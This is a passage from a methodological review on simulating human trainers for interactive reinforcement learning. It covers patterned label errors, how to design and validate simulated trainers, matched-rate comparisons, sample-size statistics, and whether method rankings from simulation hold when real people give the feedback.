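- Similarity errors fall on pairs of clips that resemble each other. One version compares the recorded states and actions directly. Another compares compressed descriptions, called embeddings, from a neural network.
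- Magnitude errors fall on pairs in which the robot's joints work much harder in one clip than in the other. The idea is that violent movements look unstable and confuse the trainer.
- Margin errors fall on close calls, the pairs to which the agent's reward model gives nearly equal totals.
- Hybrid errors combine closeness with one of the other criteria. Each pair gets the score α × feature score + (1 − α) × uncertainty score, and the pairs with the highest scores get wrong labels.
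- Adversarial errors fall where RIME's filter is least likely to notice them. No real trainer could make them on purpose, because choosing them takes both the correct answers and the current reward model.

Anyone who reuses the magnitude formula will have to rescale it. As printed, it gives a flip probability of 50% when the joints work equally hard in both clips, which is far too high for an overall error rate of 10%.

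The main experiments used three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a running half-cheetah and a four-legged walker. The first two agents received 1,000 labels and the third 4,000. These are RIME's average returns over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong:

| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (uniform flips) | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
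| Similar embeddings | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Different joint effort | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Close calls | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Close calls between similar clips | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Close calls with similar embeddings | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Close calls with different joint effort | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Every designed error did more harm than uniform flips in HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but six of the eight did less harm in Walker. Across all four error rates, the designed errors led to a lower average return than uniform flips in 65 of 96 comparisons.

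The smaller gaps in this table are uncertain. In Walker, the difference between 363 and 517 could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviations are 177 and 228. The case for milder errors there rests on several results that agree.

In Walker, with the same number of labels and 30% uniform flips, Cheng and colleagues reported a return of 741 for RIME, about twice what Li and colleagues measured. In Quadruped, the two papers agree closely (301 and 313). Some of the designed errors may therefore look mild in Walker only because RIME's return with uniform flips was unusually low in Li and colleagues' experiments.

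Li and colleagues also tested three methods without a filter: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. SURF creates extra labels from its own reward model, and RUNE explores where its reward models disagree. By Li and colleagues' count, RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped. RIME did better on the final returns in their tables, with the highest average in 6 of 32 combinations of error type and error rate for HalfCheetah, 16 of 32 for Walker and 23 of 32 for Quadruped. So the filter often helped in Quadruped but rarely in HalfCheetah.

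RIME could do much worse than PEBBLE, which trusted every label. In HalfCheetah, with 40% of the labels wrong and the errors on comparisons between similar clips, RIME's return was 0.04, while PEBBLE's was 280.

No type of error was the hardest for every method, so researchers cannot treat any one simulated trainer as the worst case. At a 30% error rate in HalfCheetah, errors on close calls between similar clips cut RIME's return from 473 to 295, but PEBBLE did slightly better with these errors than with uniform flips (514 versus 466). Even the adversarial errors, which Li and colleagues designed to defeat RIME, did less damage than uniform flips in Walker at all four error rates.

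### Why the pattern of errors matters

RIME's filter works because a random flip usually contradicts what the reward model has learned from the other labels. Suppose the filter's threshold is 2.5. If the model gives the better clip a probability of 95%, a wrong label has a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.0, and the filter removes it. If that probability is only 52%, a wrong label has a loss of 0.73 and a correct one 0.65. No sensible threshold can separate these two losses, so the wrong label stays in.

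If the wrong labels are also consistent with one another, they look like a genuine preference. For example, a trainer might pick the robot that leans further forward whenever two clips are close. The reward model can fit these choices by rewarding forward lean, and it then correctly predicts the trainer's next mistake. As a result, the filter keeps the mistaken labels and may reject correct ones that contradict them. The reward model can't learn to predict random flips this way because they follow no pattern.

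Margin errors are an extreme case. At a 30% error rate, Li and colleagues' simulated trainer misjudges all of the closest 30% of pairs and judges the rest correctly. A person who finds a pair difficult would be closer to guessing. To be wrong about 30% of all pairs without doing worse than a coin toss on any of them, a trainer would have to guess on at least 60% of the pairs. The severe losses from margin errors therefore show how much harm a consistent misunderstanding can do, but they probably overstate the harm from ordinary difficulty.

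Margin errors also depend on what is hard for the agent's reward model, which a person cannot see. What is hard for the model may overlap with what is hard for a person, but researchers would have to measure how much.

Errors that follow a pattern can also be less harmful, for example when they fall on pairs of similar clips with similar rewards. Ten mistakes misstate the totals by 20 points if the rewards in each pair differ by 2 points, and by 400 if they differ by 40. Some patterns are also easy to detect. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to discount labels on clips with unusually high joint effort. In the button task with 40% of the labels wrong, the average return was 2,907 when the errors fell on pairs with different arm movements, compared with 1,238 for uniform flips.

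But similar clips do not always have similar rewards. In a task where a robot arm uses a hammer, errors on similar clips cut the average return from 4,058 to 1,378 with only 10% of the labels wrong. One possible reason is that a hammer that hits the nail moves almost the same way as one that just misses it. A simulated trainer should therefore base its error rate on how hard two clips are to tell apart, and keep this separate from how much the choice matters.

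An agent can learn better if it knows where its trainer's errors fall. In the Walker task, Li and colleagues told the agent that its trainer confused similar clips, and what share of the labels was wrong. The agent then left out that share of its labels, starting with the most similar pairs, and did better than RIME at every error rate. When it did not know the share, leaving out half of the labels still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. With a real trainer, researchers would have to measure where the errors fall and how common they are.

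Li and colleagues designed all these errors themselves and did not measure people's errors. They found a similar pattern when language models acted as the trainer, and they call for user studies to find out how often non-experts make such errors.

### Three principles for judging a simulated trainer

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* gives three principles that Rieser and Lemon first proposed for assessing the naturalness of spoken dialogue systems.

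**Consistency** means that the simulated trainer never does anything the intended trainers would not do. A trainer that flips feedback at a fixed rate is inconsistent. With C = 0.8, for example, it praises one in five of Pac-Man's steps into the ghost, which hardly any attentive person would do.

**Completeness** means that the simulated trainer can do everything the intended human trainers might do. If people fall silent, press the button late or praise a bowl to give the learner a hint, a program that only gives "right" or "wrong" feedback on time is incomplete.

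**Variation** means that a simulated trainer behaves like the people it represents without always copying their average. Like real trainers, it should sometimes do something unusual. Nguyen and colleagues' realistic advisor lacks this variation because it has the same accuracy in every run.

The principles conflict, because a program that can do anything is complete but will also do things no trainer would. Using measured probabilities resolves the conflict by keeping rare behaviour possible but rare. The principles also depend on who the intended trainers are. In Loftin and colleagues' work, volunteers and paid workers used silence differently, so a program that represents one group well would misrepresent the other.

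### A specification

The following design covers a trainer who says "right" and "wrong". It needs recordings from at least a few people and an oracle that can estimate the value of every action.

1. **Choose a person.** At the start of each run, pick one participant from the human trial at random and load that person's settings. This preserves the differences between people, and it keeps together traits that occur together, such as being both slow and lenient.

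2. **Measure the stakes.** After each action, calculate g, the number of points the agent loses by taking that action instead of the best one. Treat the action as good if g is within the oracle's tolerance.

3. **Judge the action.** If it is good, misjudge it with the person's error rate for good actions. If it is bad, approve it with log-odds of a − b × g, where a sets how lenient the person is and b how quickly the leniency fades as mistakes get more serious. If the recordings show that some situations are hard to judge for other reasons, add a term for them.

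4. **Repeat some judgements.** The first time a state and action come up, make the judgement permanent with probability f. Otherwise, draw a new one on each visit.

5. **Decide whether to comment.** Stay silent with one probability if the action seemed right and another if it seemed wrong.

6. **Delay the label.** Draw a delay in milliseconds from the person's own distribution, and deliver the label when that time has passed, whatever the agent is doing by then.

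7. **Change over the session.** If the person's accuracy on probes rose or fell, use a separate value of a for each block. Add lapses of attention only if the recordings support them.

8. **Keep a record.** For each label, save the action the trainer meant, the correct answer and the step that caused any error.

In Pac-Man, a trainer with a = 0.5 and b = 0.05 would approve 60% of moves that waste 2 points and 50% of moves that lose a 10-point pellet. The trainer would practically never approve a step into the ghost, which loses 500 points or more. These values are only an illustration, and a researcher would estimate a and b for each person with a logistic regression.

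For preference labels, B-Pref's formula can replace steps 2 and 3. If people choose the clip with the higher total 75% of the time when the totals differ by 10, then β = ln 3 / 10, or about 0.11. A small ε covers slips unrelated to difficulty, such as pressing the wrong key. To make mistakes repeat, the program can add noise to each clip's total once and reuse the noisy total, so that the same pair always gets the same answer. Unlike a fixed error rate, a β estimated from random pairs will also produce more errors when the agent asks about close pairs.

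Few trials will provide data for every setting. The researcher should test several values for any setting that lacks data, as Bignold and colleagues did with accuracy and availability, and report which values came from people.

Before using the simulated trainer, the researcher should have it judge the same recordings as participants whose data were not used to build it. Its approval rates, silences, delays and repeated mistakes should fall within the range observed in those participants. If its overall error rate is too high, the simulation probably counts a source of error twice, most often delay.

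In the experiment, the researcher can switch off one feature at a time to see which ones affect the agent. Another run should use fixed-rate flips with the same overall error rate as the full program. If the agent does equally well with both, the simpler trainer is good enough for further tests of that method on that task.

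## Running a trial with people and comparing it with simulation

Results from even a carefully built simulated trainer are only a prediction of how methods will do with people. To test that prediction, a researcher has to run the same methods on people's feedback and check whether the results agree.

### Planning the trial

The researcher should first decide which claim to test, because different claims need different comparisons. Testing whether method A works better than method B with people requires running both methods on people's feedback. Testing whether labels flipped at a fixed rate predict how well method A works with people requires running method A on both people's labels and flipped ones. Before collecting any labels, the researcher should write down the claim, the measure of success and the simulation's prediction, including how the methods will rank and how large the gap between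 them will be.

The task also has to be one where a trainer's feedback can affect how well the agent learns. In Mathewson and Pilarski's robot-elbow task, the agent learned about as well without feedback as with it, so no comparison of trainers could have succeeded. Comparing simulated runs with no trainer and with a perfect one will show this problem before the trial begins.

The next step is to recruit people like those who will use the method. Researchers are poor substitutes because they know what the algorithm needs. Each person should work with every method if time allows, since this removes differences between people from the comparison. The order of the methods should vary from person to person, because people get better with practice. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), 24 people each trained two agents, with two groups training them in opposite orders.

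If each person can do only one condition, the researcher has to keep the groups alike. During practice, Cederborg and colleagues measured how well each volunteer played Pac-Man, how much feedback they gave and how positive it was. They then assigned each new volunteer to whichever group would keep the two most similar on these measures.

During the session, the program should record every label with its time, the state on the screen, the agent's action and the agent's policy at that moment. It should also record steps without labels and save the random seeds so that the researcher can replay the session exactly. If software interprets the feedback, the program should log both the original input and the interpretation. Krening and Feigh's participants spoke to the agent, and one program transcribed their words while another sorted comments into positive and negative. If the log kept only the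 final label, a mistake by either program would look like a trainer's mistake.

The researcher should run the competing methods only after that. The methods' settings should come from simulation or pilot participants, because tuning a method on the trial's own labels makes it look better than it is.

### Replaying labels or training live

If the methods learn from recorded labels, as in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, they all get the same data. The researcher can also repeat the training many times, add new methods later and alter the labels to see what affects the results.

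But recordings suit some methods better than others. If the researcher is comparing methods A and B and recorded only A while it was learning, the labels cover the states that A visits. It is fairer to record an agent that uses neither method, or to record equal amounts of both. Methods that choose their own questions may not work with recordings. Yang and colleagues left two such methods out of their tests on human-labelled datasets because nobody was there to answer new questions.

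Recorded labels also cannot respond to what the agent does next. Krening and Feigh's simulated trainer had the same limitation. Their agent could follow each suggestion for one step or for five. When the simulated trainer gave advice 20% of the time, the agent that followed each suggestion for five steps did better at first but ended up with a worse policy, because it kept walking into walls. A person would have seen this and told it to turn. Krening and Feigh warn that they might have rejected a good setting if they had trusted the simulation. They did not report testing both settings with people, so their explanation remains a plausible argument.

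Live training lets people correct the agent, but each method then receives different feedback. A trainer may give up on a frustrating agent, leaving it with less help. This is a real disadvantage of the method, but it is weak evidence of how well the algorithm uses a given set of labels.

Live training is also slow. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) report that one run with a person took 1 to 1.5 hours, even on a 5 × 5 Pac-Man board. Their program could reduce the work by repeating a person's last answer on later steps. This would also repeat the person's mistakes, so a log should distinguish the answers people gave from those the program copied.

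A sensible compromise is to compare all the methods on recorded labels, then run a live trial with the two or three most promising ones. Methods that choose their own questions would have to go straight to the live trial.

### The matched-rate comparison

A matched-rate comparison tests whether people's errors affect a method differently from the same number of random ones. The researcher runs the method on a trainer's real labels and on randomly flipped labels with the same error rate:

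1. Count the trainer's errors using an oracle that has passed the checks described earlier.
2. Replace all the labels with the correct answers, then reverse as many at random as the trainer got wrong. If a trainer made 20 errors in 100 labels, reverse exactly 20. Reversing each label with a 20% chance could easily produce anything from 12 to 28 errors.
3. Leave the silences where they were.
4. Make about twenty flipped sets for each trainer, so that one lucky set does not decide the result. Train the agent several times on the real labels and at least once on each flipped set.
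5. For each trainer, subtract the average score with flipped labels from the average score with real ones. Then average these differences over all the trainers.

A clearly negative result means people's errors do more harm than random ones, so tests with fixed-rate flips make the method look too robust. A positive result may mean that people's errors fall where they do little damage, or that the oracle has counted some correct labels as errors. If the result is close to zero and its margin of error is small, fixed-rate flips simulate people's errors well enough for that method and task. If the margin of error is wide, the result is inconclusive.

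Researchers comparing two methods should look at the size of the gap between them as well as which one ranks higher. If method A leads by 10 points with flipped labels in simulation but by only 2 with labels from real people, it still ranks first but has lost most of its advantage.

The studies described earlier of CIFAR-10 image labels and of preferences in Atari games made similar comparisons. In both, people's labels usually did more harm than labels with artificial errors at a similar rate.

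### An example with language models as trainers

As a small addition to their benchmark of designed errors, Li and colleagues ran a matched-rate comparison using vision-language models instead of people. These models take both images and text as input. Three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, supplied preference labels for CartPole and for Soccer, in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. Li and colleagues measured each model's error rate, then trained other agents on labels flipped at random at the same rate.

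| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| | 32 | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| | 72 | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| | 32 | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| | 72 | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

With the smallest model in CartPole, the agent learned far more from the model's labels than from labels flipped at random, although 45.8% of the labels were wrong in both cases. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, where a wrong choice does little harm. A trainer who was always right about the clearest 8.4% of pairs and guessed on the rest would also be wrong 45.8% of the time. That trainer's labels would be useful because they would be right on all the clear pairs, whereas random flips introduce errors on clear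 and unclear pairs alike.

At a 7% error rate, random flips instead gave the better return. This does not fit the explanation well, because errors on similar images should still have been mild. But Li and colleagues trained only one agent in each condition with the two larger models, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Other rows suggest that chance had a large effect. In CartPole, the largest model made almost no errors, so its labels and the randomly flipped ones were nearly the same, but one return was twice as far below zero as the other. In Soccer, training with random flips gave a return of 362 at a 35.6% error rate but only 3 at 29.6%, even though fewer labels were wrong.

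Only the smallest model's result in CartPole therefore offers much support for a real difference. It shows how two trainers with the same error rate might produce very different agents, but neither trainer was a person. Li and colleagues suggest that a person might also overlook a ball hidden behind the goal, but a human trial would have to confirm this.

### Removing one feature at a time

If people's labels and random flips give different results, the researcher can look for the feature of the errors that is responsible by starting with the recorded labels and removing one feature at a time until only fixed-rate flips remain. This method is a proposal, not an established protocol.

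| Label set | How to make it | If the score changes from the previous set, the likely cause is |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | Use them unchanged | – |
| Timing corrected | Move each label to the action the trainer most likely meant | Delay |
| Order removed | Shuffle the errors among labels for the same action in the same state | Lapses of attention, tiredness or learning |
| Dependence on state removed | Shuffle the errors across all states, separately for good and bad actions | Difficult situations or repeated mistakes |
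| Fixed-rate flips | Shuffle the errors across all labels | Leniency or strictness |

To shuffle errors, the researcher keeps the number of wrong labels the same and changes which ones are wrong. Suppose a trainer gives 200 labels, half of them on good actions, and makes 30 errors on bad actions and 10 on good ones. To remove the dependence on state, the researcher spreads the 30 errors at random over all the labels on bad actions and the 10 over all the labels on good ones. Spreading all 40 errors at random over the 200 labels also removes the dependence on whether the action was good, so about 20 errors fall on each kind of action.

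Correcting the timing also lowers the error rate, so the researcher needs one set of random flips that matches the original rate and another that matches the corrected rate. The correction depends on guessing which action each label was for. If the trainer has judged some of the same recordings with the agent paused, the researcher can check the corrected labels against those answers.

The researcher can use the third set to test the software. If Advise gets all the labels before training starts, their order cannot matter, so the second and third sets should give identical results with the same random seeds. In a large game where the agent rarely visits the same state twice, the researcher has to shuffle errors among similar states instead. This also breaks up some repeated mistakes, so the third and fourth sets are harder to tell apart.

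The effect of removing a feature can depend on which features the researcher has already removed. For example, lapses may do little harm in easy states and a lot in hard ones. Removing the features in a different order will show whether the conclusion depends on the order.

### Count trainers, not learning runs

Researchers can train thousands of agents on one person's labels. These runs show precisely how useful that person's labels are, but not how useful another person's would be. The number of trainers therefore limits what a trial can show about people in general.

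If n people each provide labels for r learning runs, the average score has the variance

B² / n + R² / (n × r),

where B is the standard deviation between people and R is the standard deviation between runs with the same person's labels. More runs shrink only the second term. More people shrink both.

Cederborg and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals of 462 ± 1.1 and 413 ± 4.0 for people's labels on the two Pac-Man boards. They calculated these intervals as if the 780 learning runs were independent, although the runs came from 26 people with 30 runs each. The table shows the intervals recalculated from the published standard deviations. The middle column assumes that all the variation came from differences between people. The last column assumes that runs with one person's labels varied as much as runs with the oracle's labels, which were the same every time.

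| Board | Published interval | Recalculated, all variation between people | Recalculated, using the oracle's run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 462 ± 1.1 | 462 ± 6 | 462 ± 5 |
| 3 | 413 ± 4.0 | 413 ± 23 | 413 ± 20 |

People still beat the oracle, which scored 444 ± 2 and 372 ± 5. The main result therefore holds, but with much less precision than the paper suggests.

The correction matters more for the instructions about silence, because each group had only 13 people. Volunteers told that silence meant "bad" gave more useful labels than those told it meant "good", by 12 points on board 2 and 39 on board 3. Recalculated in the same two ways, the p-value for each gap is between about 0.05 and 0.10, so the instructions may have had an effect, but the evidence is borderline. The same people judged both boards, so the two results are not independent.

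More computing would not have narrowed the interval. On board 3, under the last column's assumption, one run per person would have given ± 23. Thirty runs reduce this to ± 20, and three hundred would still give ± 20. Doubling the number of people to 52 would reduce it to ± 14.

To plan a trial in which each person tries both methods, the researcher can estimate the number of people from

n ≈ 8 / d²,

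where d is the expected average difference between the methods divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. If d is 0.5, the trial needs about 32 people. If d is 1, the formula gives 8, but the researcher should add two or three because it is slightly too optimistic for small samples.

Many trials are smaller than their number of runs suggests. Yu and colleagues describe their results as averages over 50 independent runs, but these came from 10 volunteers who trained the agent five times each. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports 48 runs from four people, who each worked with six methods on two tasks. Even a unanimous result from four people is weak evidence, because if two methods were equally good, all four would still do better with the same one about one time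 in eight.

### Do rankings from simulation hold with people?

In most of the few studies that allow a direct comparison, the same method performed best with both simulated and human input, but the size of its advantage often differed between the two.

In Krening and Feigh's task, the agent had to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak. Their method takes action advice such as "go right" and keeps following it for a while. They compared it with Policy Shaping, the approach behind Advise, which learned from "good" and "bad" comments. In simulation, their method learned faster when it received advice 20% of the time than Policy Shaping did when it received comments 98% of the time. With 24 human participants, it also earned more reward in less training time, although people gave both agents about the same amount of feedback. Participants also found it less frustrating (p = 0.0046),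 which can't be measured with simulated trainers.

The agents ranked the same with people as in simulation, but one agent received suggestions and the other received judgements, so the trial cannot show how much of the advantage came from the algorithm.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* avoids this problem. It introduces R4, a method that learns a reward function from ratings such as "bad" and "good", and compares it with an older method that uses the same ratings. In simulation, R4 led to faster learning or better final results. It then beat the older method on two robot tasks with ratings from eight people, seven on one task and six on the other. They used from 4 to 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar rewards. Even so, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

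Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods held in one game, but most of the benefit disappeared in another. They compared four ways of using feedback, including reward shaping and action biasing, with an algorithm that switches between the four. In Pac-Man, the switching algorithm did best with both simulated trainers and people. When both gave their advice early, people also taught the agent better than the oracle did, which supports Cederborg and colleagues' result in a live setting.

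In Cart-Pole, all four methods clearly sped up learning with a simulated trainer that gave feedback on 1% of steps and was right 80% of the time. With people, who also gave feedback on about 1% of steps, the four methods were only slightly better than learning without a trainer. Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the mental effort of judging a continuously moving pole. They did not report how accurate people were, so the difference could come from more errors, a more harmful pattern of errors, or both.

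Research on dialogue systems shows how a flaw in a simulation can exaggerate the better strategy's advantage. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) describe a system they built to help drivers find music. They compared a strategy learned by reinforcement learning to one that imitated human operators, first with simulated users and then with 17 real ones. The real users tried a finished system and did not train it.

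| | Learned strategy | Imitated strategy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, simulated users | 44 | −1,741 | 1,785 |
| Average reward, real users | 38 | −628 | 666 |
| Average number of turns, simulated users | 5.9 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Average number of turns, real users | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

The learned strategy won both times, but its lead shrank by more than 60% on each measure. Rieser and Lemon found that real users tended to give the most specific information first, such as the title of a song. Simulated users mostly waited for the system to ask. The imitated strategy asked more questions, so this flaw in the simulation hurt it more. A simulated person can therefore be unrealistic in a way that favours one method, even if both methods face the same simulation. (The real users also typed their requests, while the simulation included speech-recognition errors, so the two tests differed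 in more than the users.)

The most direct evidence that a better model of people produces better rankings comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues' November 2026 study. In their experiments, a person watches a robot learn and takes over when it needs help. They first recorded eight people supervising three simulated tasks, and found that people stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress. They then built a simulated supervisor that compares the estimated value of the robot's current state with its value k steps earlier:

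progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago).

The supervisor takes over with one probability if progress is below a threshold and with another if it is not. The researchers chose k and the threshold to fit the recordings. Because people's corrections were imperfect, the simulated corrections came from a partly trained agent that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time.

Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their final success with this supervisor and compared the order with the one from their trial with four people. They did the same with two other simulated supervisors. One reacted to how bad the robot's current action was, and the other took over at random as often as people did, which is a matched-rate comparison for interventions. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

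ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

With six methods, identical rankings give a Spearman's ρ of 1, and swapping two adjacent methods gives 0.94. The progress-based supervisor reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the other two supervisors agreed with it less closely. Matching how often people intervened was therefore not enough to reproduce the ranking.

A perfect correlation between the simulated and human rankings is not conclusive, because the human ranking comes from only four people and two of the methods failed to learn within the time allowed, so their order may be due to luck. Spearman's ρ also gives a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as a swap at the top, although only the swap at the top would change which method a researcher recommends.

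In all five studies, the researchers' own new method or strategy won. A method that won in simulation and lost with people would be less likely to appear in a paper, so the published record probably makes rankings look more stable than they are.

Some papers use both simulated and human input but don't allow this comparison. Yang and colleagues tested their method with simulated preferences on walking and navigation tasks, and with human preferences on robot-hand and robot-arm tasks. With simulated preferences, it scored much higher than an older method, DPPO, on nearly all the tasks. With human preferences on the pen-turning task, it scored 6 points lower than DPPO on one dataset and 14 points higher on the other. The weaker and less consistent results could be due to the people, the tasks or the recordings.

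### What each test can support

| Test | Conclusion it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate flips | How well a method copes with independent errors at a given rate | How it would do with a person who has the same error rate |
| Simulated trainer fitted to people | Which of the simulated errors affect the method, and what to expect in a trial | The effect of anything missing from the simulation, such as frustration |
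| Language model as trainer | Whether one realistic source of non-random errors changes the result | Whether people make the same errors |
| Several methods on the same recorded labels | Which method learns most from these people's labels | How people would respond to each agent, and how methods that ask their own questions would do |
| Matched-rate comparison | Whether the pattern of people's errors matters as well as their number | Which feature of the pattern is responsible |
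| Removing one feature at a time | Which feature is probably responsible | Whether the answer would be the same in live training |
| Live training with people | Which method works better for people like these on this task, and how much effort it takes | Whether the algorithm or the feedback it received made the difference |
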